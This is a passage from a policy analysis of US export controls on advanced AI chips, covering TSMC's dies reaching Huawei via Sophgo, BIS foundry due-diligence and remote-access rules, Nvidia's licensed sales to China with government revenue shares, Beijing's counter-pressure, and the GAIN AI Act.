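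In April 2025, two people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle it. That is the legal maximum, twice the value of the sales. TSMC said that it was cooperating, was committed to complying with the law and had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. The last claim can be true only of direct sales. Moolenaar still called the penalty "potential" in August 2026, and neither TSMC nor BIS appears to have announced a settlement by early December.

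### What a foundry can know

TSMC warned investors in its annual report for 2024 that its place in the supply chain limits what it can learn about who uses its chips and for what, so it could not fully ensure that nobody diverts them. Heim thinks TSMC should still have refused this order, because the design was for AI, the customer had its headquarters in China, and there was an obvious risk that the chips would reach a company like Huawei.

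The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) accepts much of what TSMC says about foundries in general. In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), it acknowledged that contracts can forbid a foundry to analyze a customer's design file. Even with the file, it can be hard to tell how fast the chip will be. A foundry also can't see what happens to a die when another company packages it, so a customer can order a modest die and have the packager build it into a processor that exceeds the threshold.

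Since October 2023, BIS had told foundries to treat a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a red flag that the seller must investigate. The agency later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the export-control threshold. Because the memory is added to the processor only during packaging, a foundry that ships bare dies may never see it.

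These limits explain how TSMC could have missed Huawei's involvement, but they explain less well how it missed what kind of chip it was making. TSMC also didn't need to know about Huawei to refuse the order. A Chinese company ordering a large die for AI was reason enough to ask BIS for advice. According to Moolenaar, TSMC has since cut ties with other firms over similar concerns, which suggests that a foundry can find suspicious customers when it looks for them.

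TSMC also had less reason than usual to turn work away. It told investors in early 2023 that its 7-nanometer lines were less busy than before, so it could not easily have replaced Sophgo's orders. No public evidence shows that anyone at TSMC knew where the dies were going.

### The Foundry Due Diligence Rule

BIS responded in January 2025 with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. Until then, a foundry could rely heavily on what a customer told it about a chip's performance. The rule instead uses the manufacturing process and the number of transistors, which are easier to check.

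The rule presumes that any logic chip (a processor, as opposed to memory) that a foundry makes at 16 nanometers or below is a controlled AI chip for data centers. It presumes the same of any logic chip with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in newer processes. The foundry needs a license to ship these chips anywhere in the world unless it can overcome the presumption. BIS expected most customers to qualify for an exception and estimated that the rule would add only 375 license applications a year.

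One way to overcome the presumption is to show that the designer is trustworthy. BIS published a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Google's parent Alphabet and Taiwan's MediaTek. Other designers can apply unless they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS reasoned that such companies could come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information.

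The rule also created a temporary category of authorized designers for companies headquartered in Taiwan or in countries, mostly US allies, that belong to certain export control groups. These companies must have no parent in China or another embargoed country, and they must give the foundry information that it can pass on to BIS. From April 13, 2026, they were to keep their authorization only if they had applied for approved status, and then only for 180 days after applying. Six days before that date, BIS postponed it to December 31, 2026, in its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026). The agency said companies needed more time to apply and it needed more time to process applications.

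If the designer is neither approved nor authorized, the foundry can overcome the presumption with an attestation from the chip's packager that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The packager must be either the foundry itself, working outside China and the other embargoed countries, or one of 24 approved packaging companies. For products without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

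Nobody has to count actual transistors. The rule uses an approximation for each die and adds up all the dies in the package:

transistor count ≈ transistors per square millimeter × area of the die.

TSMC's 7-nanometer process fits about 90 million transistors into a square millimeter. A 300-square-millimeter die therefore has about 27 billion transistors, which is under the limit, but a package containing two of these dies has about 54 billion, which is over it. The foundry can't tell from the die alone which product it will end up in, so the rule depends on a trusted packager.

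Foundries must also send BIS a quarterly report that names each authorized designer and lists which controlled chips it bought and how many. The foundry must attach a know-your-customer form with questions such as whether a shipping agent is the final destination or whether anyone seems to be overpaying. If any answer is yes and the foundry cannot explain it, the foundry must investigate before going ahead. BIS put this duty on foundries because only a few can make such chips, and each deals with many designers and packagers.

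In Kraakman's terms, these reports make the foundry a whistleblower as well as a bouncer. But they cover only authorized designers. They did not have to include a Chinese company whose chips passed the transistor count, so BIS got the least information about the customers it was most worried about.

Another weakness was that the rule presumed a chip was controlled but did not itself require a license to ship it worldwide. That requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS announced in May 2025 it would not enforce. The older license requirement for China still applied, but a foundry could argue that it no longer needed a license to ship to an unapproved designer in Singapore or Malaysia, even if that designer was a front for someone else.

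Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to BIS in July 2026 that the decision had removed the requirement that made the foundry rule effective. Moolenaar, a Republican, called the problem an ambiguity and said that, to his committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had kept following the rule. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had testified that supplying a Chinese front company would be illegal in any case, but that is little help if the foundry doesn't know the customer is a front. For 18 months, part of the rule may have worked mainly because foundries chose to keep following it.

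### How the November 2026 rule narrowed the exceptions

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, in a broader measure that also covers chips rented through the cloud. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives designers in places where AI chips require a license fewer ways to overcome the presumption. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this depends on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent has its headquarters.

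In the most detailed account of who is affected, the South Korean trade press article *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that both transistor-counting routes are now closed to designers from China, Russia and other countries of concern. They are also closed to designers from Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. The change targets Chinese-owned shell companies in Southeast Asia that could split a design into parts below the transistor limit and order them from Korean or Taiwanese foundries.

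| Way to avoid needing a license | Designer from Taiwan or most US allies | Designer from the five added countries | Designer from China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Become an approved designer | Open | Open | Never open |
| Qualify as an authorized designer | Open, temporarily | Never open | Never open |
| Foundry packages the chip and attests to the count | Open | Closed in November 2026 | Closed in November 2026 |
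| Approved packager attests to the count | Open | Closed in November 2026 | Closed in November 2026 |

A Chinese designer now needs a license to get an advanced chip from TSMC, so BIS can examine the order before production. This removes the gap in the quarterly reports but gives the agency more applications to judge.

By the day after the rule took effect, TSMC had ordered a halt to affected work at 16 nanometers and below for customers without a license, according to *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. One source said some Chinese AI chip designers had still been using TSMC's 7-nanometer process until then, though Reuters could not verify under what arrangements.

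Chinese customers can generally still use the older 28- and 40-nanometer processes if their chips have no high-bandwidth memory and need no advanced packaging. The presumption does not cover ordinary 28-nanometer chips, so TSMC set these conditions either out of extra caution or because of how it reads other rules, such as the separate controls on memory. TSMC's staff must also look more closely at customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packagers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through subsidiaries in the United States or Europe.

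The new rule also affects chips that have little to do with AI. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, reports a threat to chips for smartphones, televisions and cars. A rough calculation shows how broad the rule is. TSMC's 16-nanometer process fits about 29 million transistors into a square millimeter, so even the largest die a standard lithography machine can print in one exposure, about 858 square millimeters, would have only about 25 billion transistors. A product with a single 16-nanometer die therefore couldn't reach the old limit of 30 billion, but a Chinese designer now needs a license for it.

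BIS did not trust the people supplying the information, so it gave up a test that let harmless chips through. Whether this leads to over-compliance, where lawful customers lose access because nobody wants the risk of supplying them, depends on how quickly BIS licenses ordinary chips.

### Stopping a breach and finding one

Concentration made the breach easy to stop. A single order to TSMC in November 2024 halted a whole class of shipments, and two years later the company was suspending production within a day of a new rule. Samsung, the nearest alternative for many customers, also suspended some shipments to China, according to the *Financial Times*. A chip designer that loses access to both has few other manufacturers to choose from outside China.

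Neither TSMC's compliance staff nor BIS is known to have noticed the breach before TechInsights opened a processor, and by then TSMC had been making the dies for many months. A teardown can find diversion only after the chips have reached a product and someone outside the supply chain has obtained it. BIS could routinely commission teardowns of new Chinese processors at little cost, but these would mainly deter future front companies and would not recover dies that had already left Taiwan.

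Concentration helped investigators once they had the die. Because TSMC makes nearly all advanced chips outside China, they could trace the die to one company's order books, where it matched a single customer's design. If ten foundries had offered similar processes, the search would have taken longer. But with so much production in one company, a failure in its checks can let through millions of dies.

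The new rule makes BIS more likely to catch a front company before production, because BIS now examines more of the designers itself. The rule helps less when a front company looks like a legitimate designer in an allied country. BIS would have to recognize it as a front during the approval process, and BIS has fewer engineers than TSMC and knows less about what customers normally order.

### Can Washington punish TSMC?

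BIS could fine TSMC without harming the American companies that depend on it. The size of the fine is hard to predict. Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* notes that BIS settles most cases for less than the maximum, often much less. Past penalties for sales to Huawei, SMIC or a SMIC affiliate range from 3 to 200 percent of the value of the goods. The hard drive maker Seagate settled its case in 2023. In the most recent Huawei case, Bosch is to pay a $36 million penalty (Morales, 2026).

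| Company | Value of sales | Penalty | Penalty as share of sales | Same share of TSMC's $500m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries | $17.1m | $0.5m | 3% | $15m |
| Seagate | over $1.1bn | $300m | about 27% | $136m |
| Bosch | $72m | $36m | 50% | $250m |
| Applied Materials | $126m | $252m | 200% | $1bn |

Even a $1 billion penalty would be about 1 percent of TSMC's 2024 revenue of roughly $90 billion, or ten days of its profit that year, so TSMC could pay it without cutting production. The government has also shown that it will penalize a company the chip industry needs. It imposed the maximum on Applied Materials, which supplies tools to nearly every advanced chipmaker. In November 2026 the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said export-control penalties had risen eighteen-fold from the previous administration.

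Washington may still be willing to act despite the long wait. BIS settled with Applied Materials more than three and a half years after the company's last violation. BIS usually has five years from a violation to bring a case, so the earliest deadline for the 2023 shipments would fall in 2028.

American dependence on TSMC matters more for penalties other than fines. The US government could hardly cut TSMC off from American tools without hurting American chip designers, so a suspended penalty of that kind, like the one in the Applied Materials settlement, would do little to deter TSMC.

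The US government also wants TSMC to invest in American manufacturing. In March 2025 the company announced at the White House that it would invest another $100 billion in the United States and build five more facilities there. Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick plans a broad tariff on chips, with an exemption for companies that commit to manufacturing in America. Lutnick's department is also investigating TSMC. It could reduce the fine in return for more investment, or use the investigation to press for it, though there is no public evidence that it has done either. A tariff is a more believable threat than a cutoff because officials can choose the rate and raise it gradually, but TSMC's American customers would bear part of the cost.

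TSMC has strong reasons to cooperate even without these threats. North American customers brought in about 70 percent of its revenue in 2024 and Chinese customers about 11 percent, so it would be unwise to risk its North American business to keep its Chinese customers. This explains why TSMC drops a customer quickly once BIS objects, but it gives the company less reason to spend money investigating customers before anyone objects.

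The government therefore has more control over the chips TSMC will make than over those it has already made. The United States loses little by ordering TSMC to stop certain shipments, and BIS can do so without proving that TSMC did anything wrong. The November rule took effect on the day it was published, and it may cost TSMC more in lost Chinese orders than a typical fine would.

### Taiwan's own controls

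Taiwan's government can inspect TSMC's factories and seize its records, which American officials cannot do on their own. Its trade law requires permits to export strategic high-tech goods, and in June 2025 its International Trade Administration added Huawei and SMIC to the list of companies that Taiwanese exporters cannot supply with such goods without one. That was eight months after the teardown and almost five years after the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC. The listing makes direct sales without a permit illegal under Taiwanese law too, but it would not by itself have stopped Sophgo's orders, because someone would first have had to connect Sophgo to Huawei.

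Taiwan has put more effort into keeping chipmaking knowledge at home than into checking who buys the chips. Since 2022 its National Security Act has punished stealing core technologies for China or other foreign powers with five to 12 years in prison, and the government's list of those technologies includes chipmaking at 14 nanometers and below. Taiwan also requires TSMC's plants abroad to stay at least one generation behind its best plants at home. The United States also wants to keep this knowledge from China, but the limit on foreign plants applies to Arizona too, so American companies will still depend on Taiwan for the newest chips after TSMC's new plants open.

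## Nvidia's sales to China

Unlike TSMC, which says it often can't tell who will use the chips it makes, Nvidia knew who its large Chinese customers were, and it wanted to keep them. Sales to China brought in about $17 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025, or 13 percent of the company's revenue. Nvidia responded to successive American export limits by designing chips that fell just below them, while its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that the limits were a mistake. By 2026 Nvidia had permission to sell China a better chip than any it had designed for that market, but the Chinese government was blocking most imports of it.

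### Designing chips to fit the limits

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a license for China if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a TPP of about 5,000 and a link speed of exactly 600. Within weeks Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with the link slowed to 400. In 2023 it slowed the H100's link too and sold the result as the H800. A slower link makes it harder to train one large model across thousands of chips, but each chip could do as much arithmetic as the original.

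BIS closed this route in October 2023 by dropping the link-speed test. It also began to limit performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area, to stop buyers from getting around the TPP limit with many small chips. A lower tier of controls started at a TPP of 2,400. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performed 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gave it a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368.

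That is 15 percent of the H100's TPP, but the H20's memory was faster than the H100's. BIS had limited arithmetic performance, so Nvidia reduced it and kept the memory fast. When a model writes an answer, the processor has to read much of the model from memory for every word or part of a word, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. This made the H20 good for running finished models, though it was poor for training.

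| Chip | First offered to China | TPP | Memory speed (terabytes per second) | What stopped the sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Late 2022 | about 5,000 | 2.0 | BIS rule of October 2023 |
| H800 | 2023 | about 15,800 | 3.35 | BIS rule of October 2023 |
| H20 | Early 2024 | 2,368 | 4.0 | License requirement of April 2025, then Chinese pressure |
| H200 | December 2025 | about 15,800 | 4.8 | Chinese import limits, then Nvidia's own halt |

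In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia by letter that it now needed a license to sell the H20 to China. The agency could act quickly because the market is so concentrated that letters to Nvidia and AMD covered nearly all the American AI chips on sale there. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for H20s it could no longer sell and parts it had promised to buy. The charge was about 18 times the fine that Applied Materials later paid, although Nvidia had broken no rule. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the letter arrived and could not ship another $2.5 billion.

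### From 15 percent to 25 percent

The ban lasted three months. In July 2025, after Huang met President Trump, Nvidia said officials had assured it they would grant licenses for the H20. In August the administration announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers if they gave the government 15 percent of the proceeds. Trump said he had first asked for 20 percent and Huang had bargained him down.

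At the end of that month, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government had still not published a regulation implementing the arrangement (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia thought it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s that quarter if politics allowed, which would have brought the government $300 million to $750 million. It sold about $50 million, according to VectorShift's summary of the company's November 2025 earnings call, and the government's 15 percent share of that would be $7.5 million. Large orders never came because of geopolitics and stronger competition within China, according to the summary.

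In December 2025 Trump offered to let Nvidia sell a better chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking a higher share of 25 percent. The H200 can do nearly seven times as much arithmetic as the H20. It also has faster memory and faster links to other chips than the H800, which BIS had banned two years earlier.

### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into effect on January 15, 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory speed of 6,000, so BIS seems to have set the limits just high enough to include it. Nvidia's newer Blackwell data center chips are well above the limits.

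To get a case-by-case review, the exporter has to certify that it meets a series of conditions:

| Condition | Who vouches for it | How BIS could check |
|---|---|---|
| The chip performs as described | An independent testing lab with headquarters in the US, using samples from each batch | Repeat the test |
| Exports will not delay American orders or take foundry capacity from them | The exporter | Inspect order books, though nobody can observe what TSMC would otherwise have made |
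| Shipments to China and Macau are at most half of shipments for use in the US | The exporter | Compare sales records |
| The buyer screens its customers and keeps prohibited users from reaching the chips remotely | The Chinese buyer, through the exporter | Visit the data center, if Beijing consents |

The supply conditions protect American customers from shortages, which is a different aim from keeping computing power from China's military. The cap is also tighter than it may seem. Nvidia would have to sell two million H200s in the United States to ship one million to China, and by late 2025 it had sold only about four million chips from the whole Hopper generation, which includes the H200.

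The rule places the heaviest obligations on the buyer. According to Baker McKenzie, a law firm, a Chinese cloud company must promise that no prohibited user will gain access to the chips or any algorithm trained on them. It must also promise not to share the weights (the numbers that make up a finished model) of models trained on the chips with anyone not named in the license application, unless BIS agrees. The application must describe the data center's physical security and list remote users who are located in, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

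Kraakman writes that gatekeepers must be able and willing to stop misconduct, but a Chinese cloud company may be neither when the prohibited user is its own country's military. Chinese law also lets companies sue those that help carry out foreign sanctions against them. If BIS discovers the prohibited use, it can refuse the cloud company further licenses, but that matters only while the company wants more chips. By contrast, the test in an American lab is easy to enforce but addresses a smaller risk, because Nvidia would gain little by lying about a chip that anyone can measure.

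BIS still presumes denial if an H200 is going to a Chinese company's data center outside China, or if it is shipped to China from any country other than the United States. A Chinese company could therefore get a license more easily for a data center in Beijing than for one in Malaysia. The requirement to ship from the United States makes sense because the government collects its 25 percent payment at the American border.

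### Licensed, sold and delivered

Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives licensing figures that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November. By May 11, 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 H200 and MI325X chips for Chinese companies across 21 applications. That was about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million chips Nvidia and AMD had requested. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

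Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) points out that all four are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military backing. The list does not itself forbid exports, but the Pentagon and the Commerce Department had reached different views of these customers. A BIS spokesperson replied that the January rule imposes significant security requirements on applicants.

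But the committee's records are labeled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July, Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that very few H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under Chinese import licenses in August.

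Sales then picked up. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, states that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. Nvidia did not say how many chips it sold, but prices allow a rough estimate. In late 2025, a server with eight H200s cost about $300,000 in China, or $38,000 per chip including the rest of the server. If Nvidia received between $25,000 and $38,000 per chip, it sold between 63,000 and 96,000. This is consistent with another Reuters report, AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), in which one source said that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips.

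Two people told Reuters for the same report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to allow them into mainland China. If Nvidia had sold them all that quarter, $2.4 billion would mean $4,000 per chip, which is far too low. Some of the stock may still have belonged to Nvidia or its distributors, or the sources may have been wrong about its size. The safest reading is that tens of thousands of licensed H200s had reached users in mainland China by November, roughly a tenth of the number BIS had approved.

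On November 17, Kress, the interim chief executive, said Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason. Huang had resigned the week before amid allegations involving a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation for diverting Nvidia chips. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said national security was making "major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Either Beijing's import limits or the political attention after Huang's departure would have been reason enough to stop.

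Stopping cost Nvidia little, because the $2.4 billion was about 2 percent of the $115.8 billion in revenue that it reported for the quarter. The H20 had made up about 10 percent of a much smaller total in early 2025. Nvidia's August forecast for the quarter had also assumed no sales of AI processors for data centers in China.

The January rule was still in force in early December 2026, and the government had not announced that it was withdrawing the licenses. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further restrictions. The H200 therefore remained legally available to China, although Nvidia was not shipping it and Beijing was not admitting it in large numbers.

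Chinese companies have turned to a less powerful chip that Nvidia can still sell them. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards at about $11,400 each, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Chinese orders totaled more than six million cards, worth almost $70 billion. Nvidia's production capacity limits sales of this card more than the export rules do. Nvidia told partners that they might get only 5 to 10 percent of what they had ordered, and by November the estimate had fallen to 1 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*.

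### Selling permission

A revenue share gives the government a reason unrelated to security to approve sales, because the Treasury loses revenue when officials refuse an order. If companies paid $25,000 each for all the chips that BIS had approved by May, the total would be about $22 billion, and the government's 25 percent share would be $5.5 billion. At the same price, its share from the full 3.4 million chips that Nvidia and AMD requested would have been about $21 billion.

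These sums are small next to federal revenue of about $5 trillion a year, so the need for money probably didn't drive the policy. National security doesn't justify the charge either, because taking a quarter of the price doesn't make a sale any safer. The charge may matter more for its effect on bargaining than for the money it raises. Once the government has named a rate, a company can offer a higher one for permission to sell a better chip. American officials also have a harder time asking the Netherlands or South Korea to give up sales to China while the US government takes a cut of Nvidia's.

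The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, citing three people with knowledge of the matter. This is evidence of political pressure on licensing, but it does not show that revenue was the reason. Trump had also promised the sales after a summit with Xi Jinping, and slow licensing would have undercut that promise. Nvidia, however, says the review took more than half a year and that approvals came in limited volumes. Both accounts can be true if staff reviewed the sales cautiously while their superiors pushed them to move faster.

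The charge also affects Nvidia's incentives. The company's gross margin is about 75 percent, so after paying the government it would keep roughly 50 cents of gross profit on every dollar of H200 sales to China, which is still very profitable if the alternative is no sale. But if Nvidia could sell the same chip to an American customer at price P, a Chinese buyer would have to pay P / (1 − 0.25), or a third more, for Nvidia to earn the same amount. When chips are scarce, the charge therefore encourages Nvidia to favor American customers, which is also the aim of the supply conditions in the January rule.

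Lawyers raised two main objections to the 15 percent arrangement. The first is that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, a ban the Supreme Court has applied strictly. In 1998 the Court struck down a harbor charge on exported goods because it was based on the value of the cargo and not on the services the ship had used, and a share of revenue is also based on value. The second is that the Export Control Reform Act, which gives BIS its powers, bars the government from charging a fee to consider a license application. The administration could answer that Nvidia agreed to pay, but a company that needs a license to export is not in a strong position to refuse.

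The 25 percent charge is instead a tariff. Trump imposed it by proclamation the day before the January rule took effect, and it applies to advanced chips made abroad that pass through the United States on their way to foreign customers. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to import it for testing and then export it again. The Constitution allows taxes on imports but not on exports. Because the tariff exempts chips that stay to support American industry, in practice it falls on exports, and a court could treat it as an export tax. But the tariff may never be challenged in court. Nvidia and AMD pay it and would be the natural plaintiffs, but they depend on BIS for licenses and would risk losing the sales if they won.

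### Beijing's side

China could also put pressure on Nvidia. In December 2024, a week after a new round of American chip controls, China's market regulator opened an antitrust investigation into the company over its purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment. China had approved the purchase in 2020 on the condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms, but American law had since forbidden Nvidia to sell those customers its best products. In September 2025, during trade talks with the United States, the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken Chinese antitrust law. Nvidia said it complied with the law in all respects.

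Violations can bring fines of 1 to 10 percent of a company's sales in the previous year. The timing suggests that Beijing wanted something to bargain with. In November 2025, the White House said China had agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies as part of a wider truce.

Nvidia also faced pressure over the security of its chips. In May 2025, members of Congress proposed that exported AI chips be able to report their location. On July 31, just after the US government had agreed to let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China, the Chinese internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chip contained a "backdoor", a hidden way to track it or switch it off. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. Its security chief added that building them in would be dangerous because hackers could find and use them.

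No public evidence shows that the H20 had such a feature. But Nvidia aimed its answer at Washington as well as Beijing. Chips that could meter their own use, like those in the proposals Ansari describes, would help enforce export rules after a sale, but they would also give Chinese buyers a good reason to distrust them. Nvidia can't easily offer the US government such a control while assuring the Chinese government that it doesn't exist.

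Chinese officials also discouraged purchases of Nvidia's chips. In August 2025 they urged companies not to use the H20, especially for government work, and Nvidia asked some suppliers to stop producing parts for it. In September the internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with American limits. In November, Reuters reported that state-funded data centers had to use Chinese AI chips.

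China restricted the H200 more selectively. The Information reported in July 2026, according to AsiaOne, that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited quantities for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 chips in total. Beijing wanted them to use Chinese processors first for running models (inference). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the companies had to keep most of the chips the United States had licensed to them outside the mainland.

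That left few places to put the chips. The American rule favors exports to China but presumes denial of exports to Chinese companies' data centers elsewhere. Hong Kong meets both governments' conditions, since BIS treats it as part of China, but it lacks the electricity to run so many chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. The lack of electricity may help explain why so many chips were in storage there.

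### Do the controls build up Chinese rivals?

Nvidia mainly argues that the controls create competitors. Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia would buy from Huawei, giving its engineers more money and more customers to learn from. Programmers who would have written for Nvidia's software, CUDA, would write for Huawei's instead. Eventually Huawei would sell chips abroad too, and the United States would lose both the market and its influence over it. Huang said in April that conceding China was "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He has also said that the restrictions cut Nvidia's share of China's market for AI data center chips from nearly 100% to zero.

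Nvidia has an obvious interest in saying this, but the mechanism is plausible. How much it matters depends on whether Huawei can make more chips when demand rises, and for now manufacturing capacity seems to limit Huawei's output more than demand does.

Huawei's main manufacturer, SMIC, doesn't have ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so it has to make fine features by exposing each wafer several times with older equipment, which takes longer and spoils more chips. Memory may limit Huawei's production even more. Each of its Ascend 910C processors uses eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and the United States has restricted sales of this memory to China since December 2024. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that CXMT, the leading Chinese supplier, might make two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 processors. Huawei had a large stock of foreign memory, but it can use that only once.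 Its earlier output also overstates what Chinese factories can do, because many of its processors probably contained the dies that TSMC made for Sophgo.

Forecasts of Huawei's production vary with assumptions about yields and stockpiles. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Each has about 80 percent of an H100's speed, so together they would equal about 480,000 H100s. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who favors strict controls, estimated in December 2025 that the computing power of all Huawei's AI chips would equal 5 percent of Nvidia's output in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The percentage would fall even if Huawei made more chips every year, because Nvidia was growing faster. According to Huawei's published plans, its new chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, has about half the H200's speed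 on 8-bit arithmetic.

By the end of October 2026, sellers in China were asking more than 6 million yuan, or about $920,000, for a server with eight H200s, about three times as much as a year earlier. Growing demand for AI explains part of the rise, but buyers would hardly pay so much if Huawei could supply enough comparable chips. Buyers also ordered six million workstation cards that Nvidia had not designed for large data centers. Chinese chips could still dominate the official market, because they are what companies are allowed to buy.

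So extra demand can't raise Huawei's chip output much in the short run. But it can increase Huawei's profits and justify new factories, and it gives programmers a reason to fix Huawei's software. This makes Nvidia's argument stronger for the 2030s than for 2026, and production figures from the first few years can't show whether it is right.

The opposing view is that Beijing would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, and Huawei announced its first Ascend processors in 2018, four years before the first controls on AI chips. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for its own industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware, according to Technopolis News. Events in 2025 and 2026 support this. Washington reopened the market twice, first for the H20 and then for the much better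 H200, and both times Chinese officials held back companies that wanted to buy.

But those events came after three years of controls, which may have changed Beijing's mind. Before 2022 China subsidized its chipmakers but let its technology companies buy as much from Nvidia as they liked. Those companies had little reason to spend engineers' time on worse Chinese chips. After Washington had banned the A100, the H800 and the H20 in turn, they had to plan for the next ban. The controls probably sped up the shift to Chinese chips, as Nvidia says. But Washington may not be able to reverse the shift by allowing sales again, since Beijing now decides how much Nvidia can sell.

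The way Beijing divides the market further weakens the case for sales. Nvidia's chips can hold Huawei back only by taking its customers. Officials can get the computing power China lacks and still protect Huawei's customer base by admitting H200s mainly for training, which Huawei's chips do less well, and reserving inference for Chinese processors.

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies hold just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power, which implies about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so the H200s that BIS had approved by May would have almost doubled that stock. They also have nearly twice the computing power of Huawei's planned 910C production for 2026.

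China would gain immediately from the sales, while the United States would gain a delay in Huawei's growth. Nobody has measured that delay, and Beijing can prevent it. Nvidia's case for selling to China would be stronger if SMIC and CXMT overcame their production limits, because Huawei could then make any sale that Nvidia lost. Whether they overcome those limits depends partly on what ASML, Applied Materials and the foreign memory makers are allowed to sell to China.

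## The GAIN AI Act: cloud companies against their chip supplier

Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's biggest American customers, wanted it to sell less to China. In 2025 they backed the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act (GAIN AI Act), which would have made chip sellers serve American buyers before Chinese ones. It would also have let "trusted" American companies send AI chips to many of their own data centers abroad without a license. Nvidia and the White House kept the bill from becoming law, but its main sponsor proposed a stricter one in 2026, which Congress was close to passing in early December.

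### Americans first

Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren led the effort behind the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), which they introduced that November. The bill would require a license to send AI chips for data centers to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a "country of concern". Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* counts about two dozen such countries, including China.

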